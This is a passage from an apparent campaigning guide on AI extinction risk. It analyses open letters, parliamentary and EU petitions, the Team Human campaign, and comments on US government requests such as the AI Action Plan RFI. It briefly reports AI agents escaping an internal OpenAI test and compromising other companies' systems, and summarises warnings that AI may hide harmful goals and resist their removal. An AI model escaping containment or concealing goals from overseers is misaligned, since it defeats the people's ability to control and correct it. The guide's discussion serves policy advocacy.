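No government has adopted the prohibition the statement calls for. Sanders announced legislation for a ban eleven months later, but he wanted a permanent one, while the statement includes conditions for lifting it. His announcement also came after a summer of alarming incidents. For both reasons, the timing is at most weak evidence that the statement led to his proposal.

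OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* as companies within a day or so, but the employees had not forced a concession from reluctant managers. OpenAI had helped with the wording, and Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June. Altman also said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. That shows access to people who could act on the request, but not that they accepted it.

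On 3 September 2026, five state legislators issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which called for coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier". They wanted companies to set up a jointly negotiated framework at once, with independent checks, whereas the employees had asked only for tools that might be useful later. The legislators gave AI agents hacking companies as a reason and did not cite the employees' July letter. The matching phrase makes some influence likely but does not establish it. The legislators had written their state safety laws before September, beginning with California's in 2025, so the letter did not lead to those laws. The heads of several AI companies also called for a slowdown that September.

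### When organisations sign

Organisations can bring members, staff and lobbyists to a campaign, while an individual signatory may do nothing after signing. The Future of Life Institute tried to recruit such groups for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presents it as a joint statement by faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive campaigners. Individuals could also sign, and the organisers asked for an institutional email address to help check identities.

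Broad membership made the text much longer. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles, including child protection, labels for AI-generated content, privacy and criminal penalties for some executives. One of the principles is the ban on superintelligence, slightly changed from the 2025 statement. That statement required consensus that development "will be done safely", but the declaration requires only that it "can be done safely". The newer condition is easier to meet, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists long before they trust every company to use it.

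Organisations also have positions to protect. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported the "spirit" of the principles in a separate statement that added eight policies on subjects such as collective bargaining and retraining. A supplement like this can keep a valuable ally's support without reopening the text for everyone else.

Politicians can choose the easiest items from a long list of demands. A government could require labels on AI-generated images and truthfully claim to have acted on the declaration, while doing nothing about the race to superintelligence. A campaign focused mainly on extinction should agree with its partners beforehand which clauses they will defend in negotiations.

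### Criticisms and the organisers' replies

Many critics of the pause letter said it fed hype about AI, because warnings of enormous power are free advertising for the companies that sell the technology. The Future of Life Institute replied that many leading scientists thought AI could match people at almost any task, and that several labs were openly trying to build such systems. It accepted that it might be wrong but thought the stakes justified the warning. In 2025, Tegmark conceded that plenty of AI was overhyped but argued that progress had still been faster than most people predicted.

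The hype objection is strongest against the *Statement on AI Risk*, because company heads could sign it, appear responsible and carry on as before. It makes little sense against the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories want to prohibit what those companies are trying to build.

Other critics complained that the letter was vague, because nobody could say exactly which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4". The Institute answered that the computation used in training is a good guide to a system's power, so a pause could apply above a set amount, but it did not propose a figure. *Pacing the Frontier* is vaguer still. The policy researcher Tim Fist observed that it does not specify what form any intervention would take or provide the evidence that lawmakers would need. Mowshowitz replied that adding either would have been a serious mistake. He is probably right if the aim is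 to collect signatures, but someone then has to write the missing proposal, or officials could meet the request by funding a small research programme.

A letter also cannot be enforced. The Institute argued in 2023 that companies might privately want a pause but feared their competitors, so a public promise by all of them would remove the pressure. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after voluntarily halting some of them. The comparison is generous, because those scientists mostly controlled their own experiments, while AI researchers need the consent of managers and investors to pause.

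The Institute responded to the fear that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, but it also admitted that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. A longer pause would have given governments more time to act, but it would also have given rivals more time to catch up.

Employees have some power over their own company because they can leave. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post gave the example of OpenAI's staff, whose 2023 letter helped bring Altman back after the board removed him. The commenter doubted that *Pacing the Frontier* would work the same way, since the US government does not depend on the signatories and dislikes giving international bodies control over important technology. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* also described the appeal as futile with current national leaders,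 and too late after billions of dollars of investment.

Engadget added that damage to the environment, creative work and employment was already mounting. Critics had made the same complaint in 2023, and the Institute replied that working on future harms did not rule out working on present ones, citing its support for the EU's AI Act. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the world had to deal with misinformation and malicious use as well as extinction. Both replies are reasonable, but they appeared in supporting documents, so a minister who hears only the 22-word statement won't learn that its organisers care about other harms.

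Soares makes the opposite complaint about *Pacing the Frontier*, that its language is too soft. He compares AI to a bridge that some engineers give a 2–20% chance of disaster and others more than 90%. The authorities would close such a bridge at once, he argues, and nobody would begin a joint statement about it by promising better commutes. He also objects to the phrase "emerging risks", which the public may take to mean hacked companies when some signatories mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was worth accepting to get those signatories.

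Soares still called the letter progress. Campaigners do not have to put everything into one text, and Leo Gao signed both the 2025 call for a prohibition and the 2026 letter. Campaigners can use a mild letter to show how many insiders will support preparation, then a stronger one to find out which of them will ask for a ban.

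## Running a mass petition

Few campaigns can persuade the head of an AI company to sign a letter, but anyone can start a petition. The organiser first has to decide where to host it. Officials must respond to a petition on a parliament's own site if it gets enough signatures, but the organiser may never learn who signed. The UK Parliament, for instance, does not give a petition's creator the signers' email addresses. If the campaign hosts the petition on its own site, it can contact signers again, but nobody is obliged to respond.

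### What signatures trigger on official sites

Any British citizen or resident can start a petition to the UK Parliament. Once five people support it, staff of the Petitions Committee, which has up to 11 MPs, check it against the rules (Castel, *Parliamentary e-petitions*). The main rule is that petitioners must request something the government or Parliament has the power to do. An accepted petition stays open for six months.

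| System | Signatures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | 10,000 | The government publishes a written response |
| UK Parliament | 100,000 | The Petitions Committee considers the petition for a debate |
| European Citizens' Initiative | 1 million, with minimum numbers in at least seven EU countries | The organisers meet the European Commission and speak at a hearing in the European Parliament, and the Commission replies formally within six months |

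A petition that reaches 100,000 signatures is likely to be debated, but not certain to be. Between 2015 and 2022, 302 petitions passed that number and 247 of them got a debate. The committee also scheduled debates on 53 petitions with fewer signatures, mostly as part of wider discussions. One of them, about children without beds of their own, had 18,496. Petition debates take place in Westminster Hall, where MPs cannot vote, so they cannot change the law.

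A European Citizens' Initiative is a request for the Commission to propose an EU law. At least seven EU citizens living in seven different countries must organise it. The Commission registers only initiatives on subjects where it has the power to propose a law, so a call for a treaty between the United States and China would probably be rejected, while a call to ban the development of superintelligence inside the EU would have a better chance.

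In a European Citizens' Initiative, the minimum number of signatures for each country is its seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the Parliament's total seats, according to Franzoso (2025), in *Assessing the potential and challenges of the European Citizens' Initiative*. With 720 seats in total, Germany, which has 96, needs 69,120 signatures and Malta, which has six, needs 4,320. Franzoso found that campaigns can succeed with strong support in a few populous countries, while those that spread their effort across many countries have struggled. Right2Water, a campaign for a legal right to water, collected 1,236,455 signatures in Germany alone, helped by a comedian's television segment, but still had to reach the minimum in six other countries.

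A campaign that used every deadline in full would wait about three years for an answer, and AI companies could release several generations of models in that time. The European Commission takes two to four months to decide on registration. Organisers then have up to six months to start collecting signatures and 12 months to collect them. Checking and submitting the signatures can take another nine months, and the Commission then has six months to reply.

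The European Commission has registered 136 European Citizens' Initiatives and replied to 14, and none of those 14 was about AI. On 6 October 2026 it registered one on AI governance, which proposes a European digital space called ".IA".

Canada's House of Commons also has an official e-petition system. It posts the government's responses online and accepts only one signature from each email address.

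### E-petitions about extinction and superintelligence

Petitions about AI extinction risk have attracted very few signatures on the UK Parliament's site. Simon Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* (2026) asked the government to pursue an international agreement. It was open from 20 March to 20 September and had 63 signatures at one count during that period. *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* cited Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. It closed with 85 signatures, far too few for a government response.

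A petition about data centres did much better. Robert Pownall's *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres* asked the government to consult on the data centres' environmental effects and consider a halt. It opened on 26 October 2026, passed 10,000 signatures within three days and had 28,882 by 22 November, so the government must respond.

This fits the British message test in which environmental harms motivated people most. But Pownall's petition also opened after a summer of news about escaped AI agents, whereas Woolley's opened before it. How many people heard about each petition probably mattered too. Andy Bailey's *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons* also opened in October and had only 212 signatures by early November, although it concerned weapons already in use.

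The low totals may therefore mean only that no large campaign promoted these petitions. More than 200,000 people have signed ControlAI's statement on its own website, where signatures have no official effect. If half of them live in Britain, those British signers could have brought an e-petition to the debate threshold. PauseAI UK could probably bring a petition close to 10,000 signatures by emailing the people who signed up in September 2026 just once.

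A government response might not tell campaigners much they don't already know. That same month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. A petition with 10,000 signatures would probably get the same answer. A debate would be more useful, because a minister would have to defend that position in front of MPs.

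### How often official petitions succeed

Castel analysed 162,675 petitions on the UK site from 2011 to 2022. Only 1.2% passed 10,000 signatures and 0.2% passed 100,000, while 56.1% had ten or fewer. These percentages make an acceptable petition's chances look worse than they are, because staff rejected 62.2% of the total. Without the rejected petitions:

- 162,675 × 37.8% ≈ 61,500 accepted petitions
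- 1,956 ÷ 61,500 ≈ 3.2% passed 10,000 signatures
- 343 ÷ 61,500 ≈ 0.6% passed 100,000

Governments responded to 96.3% of the petitions that passed 10,000 signatures, but Castel describes the responses as often formulaic and sometimes copied and pasted. Departments usually acknowledged the problem and then explained their existing policy.

Very large petitions did not always succeed either. More than six million people signed a petition to cancel Brexit, and Britain left the EU anyway. Governments met the demands of only two of the ten most-signed petitions, both during the Covid pandemic, and it isn't clear that either petition was the reason. One was part of the footballer Marcus Rashford's campaign for free school meals, which led Boris Johnson, then prime minister, to phone Rashford. The other called for school closures. Two days after it passed 100,000 signatures, the health secretary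 ruled closures out, and he changed his mind only after casualties had risen.

Repeated petitions can also fail. Between 2015 and 2020, six petitions to ban the sale of fireworks to the public each passed 100,000 signatures, with more than 1.3 million in total. MPs debated the subject several times and the Petitions Committee published a detailed report, but the law did not change.

UK Parliament's *Petitions that helped lead to change* gives more encouraging examples, though Parliament chose them and does not claim that the petitions succeeded alone. Just over 13,000 people signed a petition for longer sentences for dangerous driving, and a 2022 law raised the maximum penalty for causing death by dangerous driving to life imprisonment. A petition to ban employers from requiring high heels had 150,000 signatures, but the government only issued guidance on existing law. In these cases, ministers'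 willingness to make the change mattered more than the number of signatures.

Initiatives at the European level have had similarly mixed results. The Commission replied to Right2Water in 2014 but did not propose its main revision of the drinking water law until 2018, and the EU adopted it in 2020. A campaign against caged farming received its reply in 2021, but five years later the Commission was still describing scientific reviews and legal assessments that would inform "upcoming decisions".

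Political scientists have therefore looked for other benefits. Leston-Bandeira's *Parliamentary petitions and public engagement*, a study of the UK system from 2015 to 2017, found that very few petitions led to action, but that they helped the public engage with Parliament. *Can you make a difference when you sign an e-petition?* (Policy & Politics, 2019), a summary of this research, lists recruitment and mobilisation among the uses of petitions for campaigners. Chaney, Jones and Fevre (2021) similarly found that few of 2,500 animal welfare petitions directly secured a policy change, but that the petitions helped with campaigning and with scrutiny of the government.

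Catherine McKinnell, who chaired the Petitions Committee before becoming a minister, says in the Hansard Society's *Do petitions work?* (2025) that petition debates "do change legislation as well". The petition she describes responding to as a minister was about grief awareness, on which the parties largely agree. A ban on superintelligence would face much stronger opposition.

### Team Human: from subscribers to signatures

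Team Human, a petition campaign backed by some of YouTube's biggest creators, launched on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety. In *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the campaign asks visitors to sign a two-sentence statement that says AI is moving "faster than our ability to control it" and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". People can read the statement in a few seconds and sign it without believing that extinction is likely.

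The campaign advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined. Mark Rober, who makes science videos, has 83.1 million, and the animation channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million. Diario TI (2026) points out that this total is not a count of unique people or signatures, and that subscribers do not automatically support the campaign. The same person may subscribe to several of these channels. Many subscribers will never see the relevant video, and some are too young to vote.

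Team Human has not published the figures needed to estimate its signatures, but a calculation with invented rates shows how quickly such an audience can shrink:

- 300 million subscriptions ÷ 3 per person = 100 million people
- 5% of them watch a video about the petition = 5 million viewers
- 1% of viewers sign = 50,000 signatures
- 40% of signers live in the United States = 20,000 American signatures
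- 20,000 ÷ 435 districts in the House of Representatives = 46 per district

The real rates could be several times higher or lower. Asking people whether they would sign would not help much to estimate them, because Battiston and colleagues found that far fewer people signed than said they would.

The sign-up form asks for a postal code, which Team Human uses to send each signature to the signer's own representative. This is valuable in the United States, where a member of Congress cares much more about 46 voters from the district than about 50,000 people outside it. A ZIP code does not always identify the district, because some cross district boundaries. Postal codes are less useful for the European Parliament, since most EU countries elect all their members from a single national constituency.

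The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. By early December there was no public report of a delivery and no published total. People in Britain and India can sign, but lawmakers in Washington and Brussels have little reason to respond to their signatures.

The petition also doesn't give lawmakers a specific decision to make. A member of Congress cannot conclude an international agreement, but could sponsor a resolution in favour of talks or vote to fund monitoring of AI chips. Team Human's website proposes tracking chips and creating an international watchdog, and links to the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, but people who sign the petition's two sentences have not necessarily agreed to any of this. Even the creators signed for different reasons. Joseph's Machines cited the July incident in which AI models escaped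 a test, while Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and Jenny Hoyos to fight misinformation. When the Center delivers the list, it could ask each lawmaker for one action in an attached letter, as long as it does not claim that every signer supports that action.

### Smaller petitions and specific requests

Resistbot, an American service that sends people's messages to officials, hosts petitions on a much smaller scale. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* has 645 signers and asks senators to co-sponsor Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. If each signer's message went to both senators from their state, the average senator received about 13 messages. *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, which supports the same bill and a separate one on emergency shutdowns, has 686 signers. A broader petition, *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation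 Before It's Too Late*, has 1,394.

These totals are tiny next to Team Human's potential audience, but the request for co-sponsorship is clearer. A senator can co-sponsor a bill in a day, and anyone can check the public record to see who has. Organisers can also pay Resistbot to text a petition to more people. Resistbot estimates that $500 reaches about 8,420 people, or about six cents each. If one in a hundred signed, each signature would cost about $6.

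Some campaigns have combined larger numbers with a specific request. In June 2025, Congress was considering a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. More than 60,000 people asked the Senate to remove it, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). Two weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Many state officials had also opposed it, so it is unclear how much the petition contributed.

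Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, later gathered more than 25,000 signatures against similar attempts to override state laws and addressed them to a commission of House Democrats working on the party's AI policy. More than 3,000 came from the districts of the commission's three co-chairs, an average of about 1,000 per district. That gives the co-chairs a stronger reason to pay attention than 46 signatures from Team Human would give a representative.

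Ekō, an online campaign group, is seeking one million signatures for its own declaration. Reaching that number would not oblige any government to reply. If a million EU citizens in enough countries instead signed a registered European Citizens' Initiative, the European Commission would have to meet the organisers and explain its decision. But people anywhere can sign Ekō's declaration, and they don't have to wait for it to be registered.

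### How petitions fail

Some petitions go to people who cannot grant the request. *Invite impartial experts to brief parliament on existential risk from AI* asked the prime minister to arrange briefings. Parliamentary staff rejected it because MPs and peers decide for themselves whom to hear. In Resistbot's *POTUS must care for humanity and halt AI superhuman intelligence development*, 133 people asked state governors and legislatures to demand an international halt. State politicians can make that demand publicly, but they cannot negotiate a treaty. The text also insults the president and wrongly places Sam Altman at Anthropic, so a governor's staff could easily dismiss it.

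Other petitions do not ask for a specific decision. UK staff rejected *Call for international halt to Artificial General Intelligence research* and *Prioritise AI safety in response to the clear catastrophic and existential risks* (2026) because they could not tell what the government was being asked to do. They gave a similar reason for rejecting *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence*, whose creator wanted to "start an international coalition". Woolley's request that the government "seek a global agreement" was only slightly more specific, but it passed the check. An organiser could reduce the risk of rejection by asking for something plainly within the government's power, such as introducing a bill or proposing a treaty at the United Nations.

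A clear request can still be rejected if it resembles an existing petition. Duplicates made up about half of the rejections in Castel's data. In March 2026 the UK Parliament rejected a petition on safe AI development and directed its creator to one about protecting jobs (UK Parliament, 2026). Campaigners should search the site for similar petitions first, because staff may treat two petitions as duplicates even when their creators fear very different harms.

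Congress has no such check on the petitions people send it. In *PLEASE Regulate AI!* on Resistbot, 27 people told Congress that it "needs to act NOW" without mentioning a bill. MoveOn's *Tell Congress to create safeguards against artificial intelligence (AI) risks* called for "comprehensive, powerful" regulation and passed 500 signatures. A representative who supports almost any AI law could claim to agree with both.

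False signatures can discredit a petition even when most of its supporters are real. Automated programs added signatures to the petition to cancel Brexit, and government technicians had to find and remove them. National authorities check the signatures on a European Citizens' Initiative, so the Commission advises organisers to collect more than they need. Campaign groups usually do their own checks, and can make their totals more credible by confirming every email address, removing duplicates and letting an outsider inspect a sample.

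Many organisers also waste a petition by never contacting its signers again. The Petitions Committee emails people about debates and inquiries on subjects they have signed petitions about. In 2016 it reported that these emails had helped increase viewing of Westminster Hall debates by around 900%. Campaigns can also ask signers to act. In February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India, PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026) linked signers to a tool that drafts an email to their country's AI officials in under two minutes. To learn whether the petition had recruited anyone, PauseAI would need to count how many of its first 1,000 signers sent that email.

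## Writing a response to a government request for comment

When a government asks for comments, anyone can send officials their own argument, whereas people who sign a petition endorse wording that somebody else chose. A good argument is useful even if only one person submits it. But writing a response takes much longer than signing a petition, and officials may disregard it if the writer misses an instruction.

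In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a request for information (RFI) on its AI Action Plan, which would set out President Trump's priorities for AI. More than 10,000 responses are public. Several come from groups that campaign on extinction risk, and they addressed officials in very different ways.

### From finding the notice to following up

US agencies announce most requests for comment in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and many collect responses on the website Regulations.gov. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found AI notices by searching the journal for eight terms, including "frontier model" and "large language model". The search returned 208 results, 40 of which were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. A campaign could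 repeat the search every week. A monthly search might leave too little time to respond, because OSTP gave people only 37 days to comment.

The "Action" line near the top of a notice gives its legal status, such as a request for information or a proposed rule. The summary explains what officials want. The Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) described a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Respondents did not have to share those aims, but they could expect officials to judge their proposals by them.

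The next step is to choose which questions to answer. OSTP listed about twenty topics, from data centres to export controls, and welcomed others. Extinction was not on the list, but a respondent could raise it under risks, safety standards or international collaboration. Each person or organisation could send only one response, of at most 15 pages, so it made sense to argue for a few actions in detail.

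The Center for AI and Digital Policy's guide, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, recommends keeping statements short, citing a source for each factual claim and making specific recommendations. It also suggests preparing the text in advance because the federal comment portal is awkward to use.

Before filing, a respondent should reread the instructions line by line. OSTP asked for type of at least 12 points, numbered pages, the respondent's name, "AI Action Plan" in the email's subject line and a set statement approving publication. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) gives the address, the title of the request and that statement before describing ControlAI, so an official can check them quickly. Agencies may publish whatever they receive, so respondents should leave out private details. They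 may also be unable to correct mistakes later. Federal Register (2025), a notice about a national plan for AI research, stated that people could not edit their comments after filing.

After submitting, the respondent should keep a copy, check that the response appears in the docket and compare it with what the agency finally publishes. Officials sometimes use responses again for other work. For example, those preparing the research plan promised to consider comments already submitted on the Action Plan.

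### How the legal duty changes what to write

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency that ignores a significant objection risks losing in court. The most valuable comments therefore give evidence of a problem the agency cannot safely ignore, such as a factual error, a cost it left out or an alternative it never considered. The writer should quote the clause, explain what is wrong with it and offer a replacement. Even if the agency rejects the comment, someone who later challenges the rule in court can point to any weakness in the agency's answer.

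In practice, courts look for whether an agency has answered the significant points raised in comments. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health efforts* describes the agency's duty more broadly, as a duty to respond to every unique, fact-based comment. An agency can group hundreds of comments and answer them together, so repeating a point adds little to its legal force.

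MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* lists a response to one such proposal, a Commerce Department rule that would have required developers to report on advanced AI models and computing clusters. In a comment on a rule like that, extinction risk is worth mentioning only where it bears on the rule's wording. It could help explain why a reporting threshold is too high, for instance, but a general warning would give the agency nothing to change.

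A request for information (RFI) has no draft rule to correct, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) promised only to take responses "into consideration". Respondents can't sue if the AI Action Plan left out their ideas. A response is more useful if it saves officials work, ideally by giving them a recommendation they can copy. OSTP required responses to include a statement allowing the government to reuse their text "without attribution". That makes copying easy but makes it harder for a campaign to prove that officials used its words.

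Draft guidance falls between the two, because there is a text to improve but no binding rule. In comments on two drafts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, MIRI asked for less optimistic language about how well tests can measure AI capabilities. It also asked for one document to cover misaligned AI systems and suggested several concrete actions to add. A document that already lists risks is a natural place to raise loss of control.

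Agencies sometimes issue final rules without proposing them first, so the public has no chance to comment before the rule is final. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) examined rules from six US science agencies between January and July 2025, including final rules issued without notice, and argues that such practices undermine public trust.

### What officials say they can use

The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, does not regulate AI, but its guidance for commenters is unusually specific. It asks people to:

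- give the docket number, and the section of the rule they are discussing
- suggest substitute wording for anything they want changed
- describe their assumptions and data, and explain cost estimates fully enough for someone else to reproduce them
- address trade-offs and opposing views.

The EPA tells the public that commenting "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters. It generally will not consider material outside the submission, such as a linked web page, and anyone who submits a video must include a written comment that covers all its points. A campaigner who wants officials to consider a finding from a book or film about extinction should therefore state it in the comment itself.

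Topazian, McGinty and Hearne found similar views among the 115 former EPA regulators they surveyed for *Understanding the Factors That Impact Federal Rulemaking* (2024). According to Tran and colleagues' summary, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The survey recorded what they remembered valuing, which may differ from what changed their rules. The EPA also deals largely with measurable pollution. Nobody can measure the probability of extinction in the same way, so a commenter has to rely on test results, incident reports, surveys of experts and figures on computing power.

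Most members of the public supply little of this. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments from the 40 AI dockets. Compared with businesses' comments of the same length, individuals' comments cited 38% fewer sources and those from civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many. About 42% of research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and every type of commenter cited them. Campaigners can therefore cite recent AI research without waiting for a journal to publish it, though the study could not measure whether any of these citations influenced officials.

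### MIRI's response and two others

MIRI usually describes the danger in very strong terms. In a briefing paper, MIRI (2024) called superintelligence "an imminent risk of human extinction" and said it would be surprised if the technology were still several decades away. Its summary of its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* is calmer. There, MIRI states its view that AI poses "existential risks to humanity", then says the response balances innovation with concerns about large-scale risks.

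MIRI discussed four areas: expanding the government's capacity to deal with AI, maintaining American technological leadership, coordinating with China, and restricting the spread of dangerous AI. Technological leadership seems to conflict with the international halt MIRI wants, but it may make sense as a source of bargaining power, since MIRI's draft treaty begins with an agreement between the United States and China. An official who wanted to race could still read the call for leadership as encouragement.

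According to MIRI, these recommendations would strengthen American AI governance whatever the reader thinks of extinction risk, and would give policymakers flexible options. An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose an official has a 10% chance of accepting the extinction argument for a measure and, independently, a 40% chance of accepting that it would help against terrorism. If the response gives only the extinction argument, the chance of winning the official over is 10%. If it gives both:

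1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 46%

MIRI reasoned the same way in its May 2025 research agenda. It proposed an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and argued that this would also reduce the risks of terrorism and geopolitical conflict. MIRI openly favoured using the Off Switch for an eventual halt.

But an official who accepts only the other reason may design the measure around it. Export controls meant to hold back China, for example, could leave American companies free to keep working towards superintelligence.

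Private citizens can answer much more briefly. In the one-page *AI Action Plan RFI*, Davis (2025) wrote as "a mere concerned citizen" who programs computers for a living. Davis called many worries about present AI systems overblown, quoted the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* in full and named some of its best-known signatories. Davis then asked the government to fund the US AI Safety Institute well, take its recommendations seriously and require developers to report their largest training runs.

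Davis admits being unsure exactly what the government should do, and the requests lack a budget, a reporting threshold and a legal basis. Tran and colleagues excluded attachments shorter than two pages because they rarely contain much substance. They would have excluded a one-page comment like this, but an official could still find an institution and an action in it within a minute.

The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement that Davis quoted, but its advocacy arm does not mention extinction in the summary of its response. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* argues for nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. It asks for technology that verifies the location of advanced AI chips, a licensing scheme for chip exports and stronger reporting requirements for developers.

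Davis and the Action Fund both wanted developers to tell the government more, but they gave very different reasons. The Action Fund's proposal suited OSTP's aims better and was more detailed. It also described AI as a race in which the United States should stay ahead, so an administration could follow much of its advice without accepting any limit on superintelligence.

### Whether to mention extinction at all

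People preparing responses disagreed about how much to tell an administration that had just revoked its predecessor's main AI safety order. *Request for Information for a New US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that officials might not be receptive but recommended responding anyway because doing so took little effort. It suggested presenting safety as a way to keep America's lead.

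One person drafting a response went further and planned to play down extinction or leave it out, believing that any request for a slowdown would be wasted. They planned instead to ask for a private committee to investigate AI's dangers and opportunities, like the one President Roosevelt set up after Einstein's 1939 letter. That committee was an early step toward building the atomic bomb, which makes it an awkward precedent for someone who wants caution.

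Several organisations began with the administration's own goals. The Center for AI Policy opens its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) by agreeing that the right policies could secure American leadership, then warns that today's AI is "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) focuses on trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing to adapt. Just Security compared responses from companies and policy groups and found that much of the discussion of safety concerned national security, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

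The Future of Life Institute made radical requests but gave reasons suited to the reader. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) asked for a moratorium on future systems that could escape human control and an off-switch on all advanced AI. It placed these requests under a heading about protecting "the presidency from power loss". Keeping power may matter even to a president who cares little about extinction.

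*Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), from METR, a group that tests advanced AI models, warns that AI systems will plausibly end up with harmful goals, hide them and resist attempts to remove them. It then asks for better security at leading developers and narrow formal standards for measuring what their systems can do. An official can follow this reasoning without first deciding whether AI will cause human extinction.

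No experiment has compared these approaches. The case for leaving extinction out is strongest in a technical rulemaking, where the agency may have no power to consider it. Omission has a clearer downside in an open request like OSTP's, because officials may conclude that even the groups best known for warning about extinction no longer consider it worth raising. Responses are also public, so an opponent could easily compare a carefully worded filing with the same group's earlier statements. For most campaigners, it is safer to include a sentence or two about extinction, followed by requests that do not depend on it.

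### Turning a vague comment into a usable one

If NIST asks the public how companies should test AI agents safely, a worried citizen might write: "AI could kill us all and the companies are out of control. The government needs to take this seriously and act before it is too late."

An official may agree with every word and still have nothing to do. This version asks for something NIST could deliver:

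"NIST should use its existing authority to publish a voluntary standard on containing AI agents during companies' internal tests. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. I suggest this wording: 'Before testing an agent that can exploit software flaws, a developer should isolate the test system from outside networks, show that staff can shut the agent down within one minute, and report any escape to NIST within 72 hours.' Isolation will slow some tests, but the OpenAI incident shows that an escape can harm other companies. More capable agents could be much harder to stop. The median respondent in a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers put the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%."

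The comment names an office, a power that office has, an action and the evidence for that action. The two time limits are invented, and a real comment should explain why its limits are achievable. An official who dismisses the survey can still accept the standard, because the July incident supports it without any claim about extinction.

The standard would be voluntary, so companies could ignore it. A writer who wants a legal requirement may have to ask Congress for a new law instead.

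### How responses fail

Form letters are the most common waste of effort. The EPA generally posts only one sample from a mass comment campaign, with the total number of comments. NITRD, the federal office that collected responses to the Action Plan RFI, removed duplicates from its public page. Changing a few words does not help much. Tran and colleagues treated two comments on copyright as duplicates because they were almost identical, except that one came from an artist in the animation industry and the other from a small business owner with clients in the entertainment industry.

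There are exceptions. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services* describes a decision about covering an Alzheimer's treatment. More than 1,000 relatives and carers of people with Down syndrome commented, and the agency dropped its plan to exclude people with Down syndrome. These commenters were directly affected and wanted one specific exclusion removed. A campaign on AI extinction risk has no equally distinct group of affected people, but it could ask engineers or security staff to describe problems they have seen at work.

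NITRD also removed submissions that did not respond to the RFI, and the EPA warns that it cannot consider comments that get lost because they lack the correct docket details. Agencies have no general duty to consider late comments. A campaign that asks supporters to comment should set its own deadline several days before the official one, because portals can fail and people need time to correct mistakes.

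Language models have made it easy to produce thousands of comments that look different from one another. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early model to write and submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received on it, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told officials, who removed them.

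Software that looks for similar wording can miss such comments. Tran and colleagues, for example, counted two comments as near-duplicates only if their similarity score was above 0.90, and a model can easily reword a letter enough to bring the score below that. Regulations.gov makes commenters pass an automated test for bots, but it accepts anonymous comments and does not require an email address.

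The EPA's guidance has no separate rule for comments written with AI. The agency may use AI to identify substantive comments and sort their arguments by theme, while people supervise the process and draft the replies, so a thousand rewordings of one argument would probably be grouped together. Mass-produced AI comments could also embarrass a campaign that warns about uncontrolled AI. Using a model to edit one's own comment carries less risk, provided the writer checks every fact and citation, because a model's output sometimes includes sources that don't exist.

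### Similar requests in 2025 and 2026

Governments regularly ask for views on AI, though the legal effect of a response varies.

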